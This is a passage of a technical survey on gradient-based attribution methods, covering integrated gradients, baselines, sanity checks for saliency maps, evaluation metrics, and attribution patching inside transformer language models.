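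The symmetry step has a gap too. Lerma and Lucas note that symmetry applies only when two inputs have equal values and equal baselines, so a method can satisfy it by using the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. For x₁x₂ at (1, 2), where symmetry doesn't apply because the values differ, the straight line from (0, 0) gives 1 to each input, while the curve x₂ = 2x₁² gives ⅔ to x₁ and 1⅓ to x₂. Lerma and Lucas still see no reason to give up the straight line, which is the simplest choice.

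### The repaired proofs

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that IG is unique under several other sets of axioms. In each row of the table, the requirement in the last column contributes most to establishing that uniqueness.

| Compared with | Other axioms | Added requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Methods with one monotone path | Symmetry | Changing an input's units does not change its attribution |
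| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, invariance to units | If the score depends only on the sum of the inputs, attributions are proportional to the inputs |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy | If the score is always at least as steep in one input as in another, its attribution per unit of change is at least as large |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth functions | Continuity | In a product of powers, attributions are proportional to the exponents |

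For ReLU networks, the third row also needs non-decreasing positivity or a modified steepness condition.

Invariance to units closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. In the example with input (1, 2), measuring x₂ in units twice as large makes its value 1. Symmetry then requires a straight path, and changing the units back keeps it straight.

Sarpong and Commey object that each proof of this kind fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. This is a fair objection to the first row of the table, but the other rows compare IG with every method that uses a baseline, whether or not it follows a path. A better objection is that the added requirements are debatable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportional shares make more sense for investors who all put in money than for the inputs of a network. With a baseline of zero, the rule for powers gives x₁ 100 times as much credit as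 x₂ in x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. This seems fair if one counts how often each input enters the product. But setting either input to zero makes the product zero, so the equal split that Shapley values give is also defensible.

The axioms do not guarantee stable attributions. For min(x₁, x₂) and a zero baseline, IG gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.01) and (0, 0.99) at (1, 0.99), so a tiny change in x₂ moves all the attribution from x₁ to x₂. Lundstrom and colleagues show that kinks in the function can make IG this sensitive, but that if the gradient changes at a limited rate, so do the attributions.

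Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best, and Sarpong and Commey cite an impossibility theorem to the same effect. The proofs still give good reasons to use the straight-line path if one accepts their axioms, but they all take the baseline as given.

### Which baseline?

With a black baseline, IG gives every black pixel zero attribution, as gradient × input does, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero there. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show that the map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the animal. They also imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar level of zero would get zero attribution, even though it would be fatal.

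With a black baseline, integrated gradients assign zero attribution to black pixels. This is correct when black means that a feature is absent, but black is often a feature itself. A white or grey baseline causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero. For the saturated function, a baseline of (1, 0) makes both attributions zero, because the output is already 1 there and stays at 1 all the way to (1, 1). A baseline should also carry no information about any object. An image of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change could have a score of zero for "elephant", but if it were the baseline, the attributions would reflect that change.

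Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives:

| Baseline | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The valid image furthest from the input | Every pixel differs from it | It still contains a lot of information about the input |
| A blurred copy | It removes detail in a way that people find natural | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
| Random noise | It has no single blind colour | Some pixels match the input by chance |
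| Many training images, averaged | The baselines are realistic | It takes more samples to converge |

Averaging over many random baselines removes the chance matches. If the baselines are training images, the method is called expected gradients. Each sample picks a training image x′ and a random point t on the path, and the attribution is the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′))

When attributions are averaged over several baselines, they add up to S(x) minus the baselines' average score. For the saturated function, averaging the results for the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives ¼ to each input. The total of ½ equals the output of 1 minus the average baseline output of ½. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that versions of the usual axioms hold for such averages. However, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often give too much credit to irrelevant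 background.

To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the top-ranked ones and measured the fall in the class score. Uniform noise and training images did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when pixels were removed by blurring them. This suggests that the test is partly circular, since removing a pixel means choosing a replacement for it, which is the same problem as choosing a baseline. In another test, which covered a box around the centre of each map's attributions, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps. Sturmfels and colleagues did not conclude that any one baseline was best.

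A baseline is easier to choose when the input has a natural comparison. O'Reilly suggests the blank template for a classifier of forms, and a photograph of the empty assembly line for a model that checks products in a factory. The attributions then have a clear meaning, because they explain the difference between, for example, a given form and a blank one. Ordinary photographs have no natural baseline, so it makes sense to compute the map with several baselines and trust the features that appear in every map. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that the field still pays too little attention to this choice.

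### Other paths

The points on the straight line are dimmed or blended images unlike those in the training data, and steep gradients at irrelevant pixels along the way can add noise to the map. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) tries to avoid this noise by adapting the path to the network. At each step it moves the pixels with the smallest derivatives. The method still satisfies symmetry, because two interchangeable pixels with the same values have the same derivatives and so move together. But different networks get different paths, so linearity no longer holds in general.

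*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* replaces the straight line with a curve that avoids regions where the score changes steeply, and it also proves that its method satisfies symmetry. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead uses a path that follows a graph of how the inputs affect one another, so the user has to supply the graph as well as the baseline. This method keeps all but one of the usual axioms.

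According to a theorem in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), a few axioms determine the attribution formula for a given smooth path. Methods that satisfy these axioms can therefore differ only in their paths, and the axioms don't determine which path to use.

### Baselines and paths for text

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. IG gives each number an attribution, and the token's attribution is the sum of these attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a word of no importance, although no actual word has that embedding. On a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, IG picked out sensible phrases, such as "how many" for questions with numeric answers. It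 also showed that the model treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

Another difficulty is that the points on the path between two embeddings generally don't correspond to words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points are unreliable because the model has learned to process only the embeddings of real words. Their method searches for real words near the path and adjusts their embeddings just enough to keep the path monotone. On one model, this reduced the average distance from points on the path to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.229. In tests of three models on three sets of reviews, their method beat IG and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations.

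Sanyal and Ren's baseline was the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short inputs. Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token, which stands in for hidden words when models such as BERT are trained to guess them. With this baseline, plain IG beat Sanyal and Ren's method. Removing the fifth of the words that IG ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more in all nine combinations. In these tests, the choice of baseline evidently mattered more than keeping the path close to real words. The question is still open, because *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) reports that a method using another path close to real words did better than existing methods on almost all measures.

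Enguehard also worried that moving every word at once produces sentences with a different meaning. He proposed Sequential IG, which moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. It scored better than plain IG in most of the tests. But completeness implies that each word's attribution, before normalisation, equals the score of the full sentence minus the score with that word masked. This is occlusion, which needs one extra run per word and no gradients, whereas Enguehard's computation took about five days for 2,000 film reviews on BERT. Sequential IG therefore has the same problem with saturation as occlusion. Its good scores are also weaker evidence for the method, because the tests themselves work by removing words.

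Some evidence suggests that the points between word embeddings can be meaningful to a model. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) fed models blends of two embeddings. The models treated a blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and their answers about whether it meows depended on the proportions. This makes gradients between two related words more credible, but it is weaker support for a path that starts from zero or a padding token, since those embeddings may not resemble any word.

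Researchers still use several baselines for text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes four for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT: zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average of all embeddings. Its baselines keep the tokens that mark the start and end of the text unchanged, so these tokens get no credit.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for a model that saw it constantly in training. It notes that autoregressive models, which generate text one token after another, have no such baseline because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. For these models, a second real prompt is a better-defined baseline. EAP-IG, a method for finding circuits in language models, takes this approach by averaging gradients at points between a clean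 and a corrupted prompt, although those points are still not text.

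## How have gradient explanations been tested, and what did the tests show?

Anyone can check a classifier's prediction against the photograph's label, but there is no label for checking an explanation of that prediction. People can outline the dog in a picture, but if the network recognised the dog by the grass around it, a map that highlights the dog would be wrong. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey consider an attribution method harder to evaluate than to produce.

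A saliency map that looks right is weak evidence of how the network reached its answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness. The filter uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembled several kinds of saliency map. The outline of a bird looks like good evidence for "bird", so a viewer can easily mistake it for an explanation of the network's answer.

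### Randomising the network

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways:

- **Random weights.** They replaced the weights with random ones, beginning at the output and working down to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. They also randomised one layer at a time.
- **Random labels.** They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

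They randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, and repeated the test on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They ran the label test only on the small networks. They compared maps using rank correlation, with and without the signs of the attributions; the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch; and a measure based on edge directions.

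| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map becomes more fragmented |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |

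SmoothGrad's maps changed too, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that the map of a bird came to resemble a noisy edge detector's output rather than pure noise. Guided backpropagation clearly failed on a network that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays. Its maps for the trained network were virtually indistinguishable from its maps for a network with entirely random weights.

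Gradient × input and IG had mixed results because they multiply by the input, which stays the same when the network is randomized. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the gradient is (2, −1, 3, −2) in the trained network and (−1, 2, −2, −3) in the randomized one. The absolute values of these gradients have a correlation of 0. Multiplying by the input gives (0, 0, 3, −2) and (0, 0, −2, −3), and the correlation of the absolute values rises to 0.85 because both maps are zero on the black pixels. If the signs are kept, the correlation is 0.13. In the experiments, the signed rank correlation also fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high.

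The result for IG therefore depends on whether one discards the signs of its attributions. Sundararajan and Taly pointed this out in a reply the same year. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified in the backward pass was sensitive to randomizing the weights.

### Can a good method fail, or a bad one pass?

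Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a map may have good reason to stay the same. A picture of a digit contains nothing else, so highlighting the digit may be correct for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or circle to some digit images, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label.

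On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object, and both gave clearly different maps for random networks. The evidence is only example maps judged by eye, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can reflect training. This result can be consistent with Sixt and colleagues' finding that such maps hardly depend on a network's later layers, because training on the new tasks also changes the early layers.

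The scoring has a flaw of its own. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that noise gets an excellent score. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. Uncorrelated noise has a covariance of zero, so this factor is close to zero and the maps count as completely different. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would pass, and the graininess of the plain gradient helps it in the same way.

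Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make it affect the output. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one region's activations are at least five times as large as those of an equally big region. By their theorem, random weights have at most about a 6% chance of making the weaker region's total contribution exceed a positive contribution from the stronger one. In networks with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, randomising a single layer can leave even the class scores largely unchanged.

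Binder and colleagues developed these arguments to explain why a different test almost reversed the randomisation results. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies. In this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and IG. Binder and several colleagues had helped to develop LRP, but the argument about noise holds regardless. The group concludes that the randomisation test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but can't be used to rank the methods that pass.

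In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström et al. (2023) propose two revised versions of the test. One reduces the effect of noise by sampling repeatedly. The other drops the similarity measure and checks how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random. Both proved more reliable than the original, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops them further. The original test is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies it to a new kind of vision transformer.

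### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tried the opposite experiment, a change that should leave the map alone. They added the same constant m to every input and adjusted the biases of the first layer to compensate:

new bias = old bias − w·m

where w is the unit's list of weights. The two networks then have the same weights, gradients and outputs for corresponding inputs. For example, the network S = 2x scores 2 at x = 1. Subtracting 1 from every input turns it into S = 2x + 2, which scores 2 at x = 0. A "black" baseline is the lowest value in the data, so it moves from 0 to −1.

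| Method | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 0 |
| IG, zero baseline | 2 | 0 |
| IG, black baseline | 2 | 2 |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on digits when they changed the pixel range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Guided backpropagation also gave identical maps for both ranges. LRP did not, because its standard rule implicitly uses zero as the baseline. SmoothGrad behaved like the method it averaged.

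When the researchers added a checkerboard to every image instead of a single number, IG failed with the black baseline as well. The baseline was still a uniform image, so the checkerboard appeared in the difference between input and baseline, and therefore in the map. Starting from a drawing of a cat, the researchers also constructed a shift that would make gradient × input produce a map of their choosing.

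For IG, this problem comes from the rule for choosing the baseline, not from the formula. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline as well cancels it out and leaves the map unchanged. Anyone who rescales the data therefore has to convert the baseline in the same way.

### Small changes that redraw the map

A tiny change to an input can greatly change its gradient map, as in the two-unit network from the first section, S = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 5 ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At (1, 0.99) the score is 3.03 and the gradient is (6, −3). Moving to (1, 1.01) switches on the second unit, which changes the gradient to (1, 2) but lowers the score only to 3.02. The gradient for x₂ is now the larger in magnitude, and it has changed from negative to positive.

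Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to 512 ImageNet photographs that would alter the explanation but not the predicted class. Each pixel value could move by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Randomly moving every value up or down by 8 left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels in the top 1,000. Deliberate attacks altered the explanations far more. In a picture of a trailer truck, an attack moved the highlight to a cloud above the truck. IG was harder to attack than DeepLIFT and the plain gradient, but it was still vulnerable.

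The gradient is correct both before and after such an attack, as in the small example, so Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network and not to the explanation method. A low robustness score therefore doesn't prove that a method is bad, though that doesn't help a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) criticize the usual tests for largely ignoring how much the network's output changed between the two images, even though a different output may require a different map. They propose a new definition of similar inputs and a metric meant to separate a method's weaknesses from the network's.

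### Deletion tests disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined a common score for deletion tests, the area over the perturbation curve. With L deletion steps and f the predicted probability, it is

AOPC = [(f₀ − f₁) + (f₀ − f₂) + … + (f₀ − f_L)] / (L + 1)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, the score is (0 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 0.33. Removing the pixels in an order that lowers it to 0.8 and then 0.3 gives a score of 0.23. A high score indicates a good explanation if the most relevant pixels are removed first, and a low score does if the least relevant are removed first. A third measure, called faithfulness, is the correlation between the pixels' attributions and the drops in output when the pixels are removed one at a time.

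Tomsett and colleagues applied these measures to 10,000 small photographs, using one convolutional network, four attribution methods and an edge detector. The results depended heavily on the details:

- With the most relevant pixels removed first, gradient × input came top if the average colour replaced them, but DeepSHAP came top if random colours did.
- With the least relevant pixels removed first, the order of the methods was roughly reversed, and the edge detector was among the best.
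- The ranking of methods varied greatly from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking every time and 0 means chance, the highest agreement was 0.48. Values below about 0.65 usually count as unreliable.

The edge detector did well because it gives low attributions to large areas of even colour, such as a patch of sky, and painting over these removes little that the network needs. Conversely, replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour leaves a visible line, so the information about the edge survives.

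The two deletion orders also gave conflicting scores for individual maps. Across images, the two scores were positively correlated for every method, up to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. A high score is good in one order and bad in the other, so a map that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. This is probably because the network's classification of some images changes easily whichever pixels are removed, so the score depends partly on the image, not just the map. These results come from a single small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as showing only that such scores can be unreliable.

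Another approach, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), trains a new network on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. ROAR takes much more computation and can evaluate only a method as a whole, not a single map. Current studies tend to report several measures. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares fifteen methods on nine metrics, including tests of whether the brightest pixels lie on the object.

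### What an attribution can't determine

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied mathematically whether an attribution can show how the output would change if one input changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, or a hospital whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

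Consider three functions of one input that all equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 1.

| Function up to x = 0.8 | Function from x = 0.8 | Attribution | Gradient at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5x | 2 − x | 1 | −1 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in every row because the total difference in output is 1. But raising the input slightly would raise the output in the first row, not change it in the second, and lower it in the third. A small ReLU network can easily represent all three cases.

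Now suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the function is rising or falling. If they answer "rising" with probability p, they are right with probability p about the first function and 1 − p about the third. The two always add up to 1, just as they would for a coin toss. The theorem generalises this to any two local behaviours one might want to tell apart:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

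Here sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of recognising each behaviour correctly, in the worst case over all models that show it. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, both qualify.
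- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear functions outside it.

The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that IG fails on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this separately, with ten networks for each of eight data sets. They varied one input feature by up to 10% of its range to find the network's true response, then tried to predict that response from the attribution. Predictions from IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, did much better on some tabular data sets, but no method did well on images. However, the image test varied only single pixels,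 so it gives little evidence about whether a map can identify a whole region.

Gradient methods still have several uses despite the theorem. It does not apply to linear models, because they are simple enough. The gradient is fully reliable for sufficiently small changes, as the last column of the table suggests. IG still divides the difference in score from a baseline among the input features, as designed. However, a positive attribution does not guarantee that increasing a feature would raise the score.

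For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly. If the output never changes faster than the input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting, with five runs, whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%. When ten inputs may change together, a success rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Equally good models may then rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model can't stay the same across them.

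### Images with a planted answer

Researchers can get around the lack of a known correct explanation by making images in which they control the evidence. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses filled or empty circles, squares and triangles as the classes and places them on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds are unrelated to the class, so any attribution to them counts as an error. Many of the shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for coarse maps like those of Grad-CAM.

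The XAI-TRIS benchmark uses tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from the game Tetris, hidden in noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses it alongside brain scans with artificial lesions. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) reports that existing explanation methods fail to highlight the tetrominoes consistently and that edge detectors, which don't use the model at all, sometimes do better.

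Part of the problem comes from suppressor variables, inputs that carry no information about the class by themselves but help the model cancel noise. Suppose x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The best model is S = x₁ − x₂. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, gradient × input gives 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. The benchmark counts the −3 as a false positive because x₂ contains no signal. But the model does use x₂, and changing it would change the score, so the attribution describes the model correctly even though it is wrong about where the signal is.

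Also, a trained network may not use the planted evidence as intended. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing artificial data with handmade models, whose workings are known exactly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead uses a set of artificial birds whose beaks, wings and other parts can be changed one at a time. The trained model's response to each change then serves as the correct answer. Handmade models give more certainty, but a method that works on them may still fail on a large trained network.

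### Do the maps help people?

User studies measure different things, and approval is the easiest to obtain. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps from three differently trained networks on how much each map helped them understand and trust the network's decision. Such ratings can't show whether a convincing map is wrong.

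A stricter test measures whether people who have seen the maps can predict what the classifier will do with new images. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes such an experiment, in which one group saw uninformative maps made without the classifier. That group predicted the classifier's decisions less well than people who had seen no maps.

Even a correct map can mislead someone who thinks it answers a different question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that users may misread maps that don't make the intended comparison clear. A map for "why a sports car?" may differ from one for "why a sports car and not another kind of car?", and nothing in the heatmap shows which question it answers.

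## How does attribution patching apply the same formula inside a language model?

Attribution patching (AtP) multiplies a gradient by a difference from a baseline, as gradient × input does for images, but it scores a language model's internal components instead of its inputs. The baseline is a second prompt that leads to a different answer. Each score estimates how the output would change if one internal activation took its value from the second prompt. Researchers can also make that replacement directly, which is called activation patching, and compare the measured change with the estimate.

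### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers often study because it is small.

The lists then pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. The first part is a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens by averaging values with weights computed from queries and keys. The second is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer.

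Both parts add their output to the token's list instead of replacing it:

new list = old list + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

This running total is called the residual stream. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about the inner workings of language models, describes each part as reading from the stream and then writing to it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the final total for a token is its embedding plus the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. The model rescales this total and uses it to compute one logit for every possible next token.

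### Indirect object identification

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

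The logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name, measures the behaviour. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of the main groups match the three steps of the procedure fairly closely:

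- Duplicate token heads detect that a name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here John) steer later heads away from the repeated name.
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name, and backup name movers, which take over when someone disables the regular ones.

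The metric in this example is the logit difference, which replaces the class score. A component that raises both names' logits equally leaves it unchanged, so it measures only the preference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to a probability because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on where it starts. However, the logit difference can improve when an intervention only damages the model. If the difference is −3 on one prompt and 3 on the other, an intervention that removes the preference for the wrong name, without adding any preference for the right one, brings it to 0, halfway from −3 to 3.

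### Activation patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains activation patching with this pair of prompts:

- **Clean:** "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", with the answer "Mary".
- **Corrupted:** "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", with the answer "John".

The metric for both is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it is positive for the clean prompt and negative for the corrupted one. The experiment has four steps:

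1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Choose one activation, such as the output of one head at one token.
3. Run the model again on one of the prompts, but overwrite that activation with its value from the other prompt and let the later layers respond.
4. Record the change in the metric, then repeat the last two steps for the next activation.

Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the clean behaviour needs that activation. Denoising does the reverse, putting a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether that value alone can restore the clean answer.

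Nanda used denoising to trace the information about the repeated name through GPT-2 small, restoring the residual stream at one layer and one token at a time. In the early layers, this recovered the clean answer only at the name after the comma ("John" in "John gave"), where the two prompts differ. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token of the prompt, which is consistent with the position of the S-inhibition heads. The experiment shows where the information is, but not what the model computes from it.

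Patching can detect only components that behave differently on the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and both should end with a name, so heads that detect these shared features won't show up. The pair above changes both the correct name and its position, since "Mary" is the second name and "John" the first. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted prompt with the order "Mary and John … Mary" would change only the name, because the answer would still be the second name. The choice of corrupted prompt affects the result, as the choice of baseline does for integrated gradients (IG).

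An activation can also be replaced with zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the activation's usual average value. They instead used averages over similar sentences with three different names. Values from a matched prompt also have the advantage that the model actually produces them, though usually not together with the other activations in the run they are patched into.

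### From patching to a gradient

Activation patching is hard to scale because every activation needs its own run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Nanda's solution is the first-order Taylor expansion. Let a be a list of activations in the corrupted run, such as one head's output, and c the same list in the clean run. Let M(a) be the metric as a function of these activations alone, with the corrupted prompt held fixed. Denoising measures M(c) − M(a), and the expansion estimates it as

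M(c) − M(a) ≈ (c₁ − a₁) ∂M/∂a₁ + … + (cₙ − aₙ) ∂M/∂aₙ

with the derivatives taken in the corrupted run. The right side is the AtP score. It requires three passes through the model, however many activations one wants to score:

1. A forward pass on the clean prompt, to get every c.
2. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt, to get every a.
3. A backward pass from the metric in the corrupted run, to get every derivative.

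After that, each score takes one line of code:

`((clean_act - corrupted_act) * corrupted_grad_act).sum()`

Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, (2, 1) in the clean run and (0.5, 1.5) in the corrupted run, and the gradient in the corrupted run is (0.8, −0.4). The score is 1.5 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 1.4, so AtP predicts that restoring this head would raise the logit difference by 1.4. Kramár and colleagues estimate noising instead, so they swap the prompts and take the gradient in the clean run.

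Nanda estimates how much computation AtP saves on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head separately at each of 100 tokens takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so AtP takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less computation. Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because one could first patch each head at all tokens together and then examine only the important heads more closely. AtP would take 300 times less computation than the 1,200 forward passes of that first stage.

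The score of an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's total score is the sum of its scores over all tokens. Scores don't add up this way across layers, because if a head in layer 7 supplies information that a head in layer 8 passes on to the output, both get credit for the same effect. The scores of all the components in a model therefore generally don't satisfy completeness.

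### The correspondence with image attribution

Each part of the method has a counterpart in image attribution:

| Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Activation |
| Baseline image | Corrupted prompt |
| Class score | Metric |
| Occlusion | Activation patching |
| Gradient × (input − baseline) | Attribution patching |

The comparison is closest for noising, where the clean run corresponds to the original picture. Denoising is more like starting with a fully grey picture and uncovering one patch. The signs in the last row may differ because gradient × (input − baseline) estimates how much the score would drop, while AtP estimates the change in the metric.

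In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) call the formula for edge attribution patching, which applies AtP to the connections between components, "essentially identical" to gradient × (input − baseline). This similarity led them to borrow IG as well, since anything that improves the image method might also improve edge attribution patching.

An AtP score estimates the result of a particular experiment, so researchers can measure its error by running the experiment and comparing the two. Tests of saliency maps have to rely on indirect evidence, because there is no agreed true value for a pixel's attribution. Researchers could compare gradient × input with occlusion in the same way, but few people regard the effect of a grey or black patch as the correct explanation of a picture.

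A measurable target doesn't settle whether the experiment answers the question that someone had in mind. The saturated function from earlier sections shows how much this matters:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The variables x₁ and x₂ can represent the values of two components of a model. Both values and the model's output are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Intervention on x₁ | Measured change in y | AtP estimate |
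|---|---|---|
| Corrupted value into the clean run | 0 | 0 |
| Clean value into the corrupted run | 1 | 1 |

AtP gives the exact effect of changing x₁ in both directions. At (1, 1) the gradient is zero, and lowering x₁ to 0 has no effect because x₂ keeps the output at 1. At (0, 0) the derivative is 1 and stays 1 until x₁ reaches 1, so the estimate for raising x₁ to 1 is also exact.

IG, however, gives each component 0.5. All three numbers are correct. Noising x₁ gives 0 because the output stays the same without x₁ as long as x₂ is present. Denoising x₁ gives 1 because restoring x₁ alone restores the output. IG splits the total difference of 1 equally because the two components play identical roles. The zero gradient looked like a defect when the aim was to divide up the output, but it correctly gives the effect of noising x₁.

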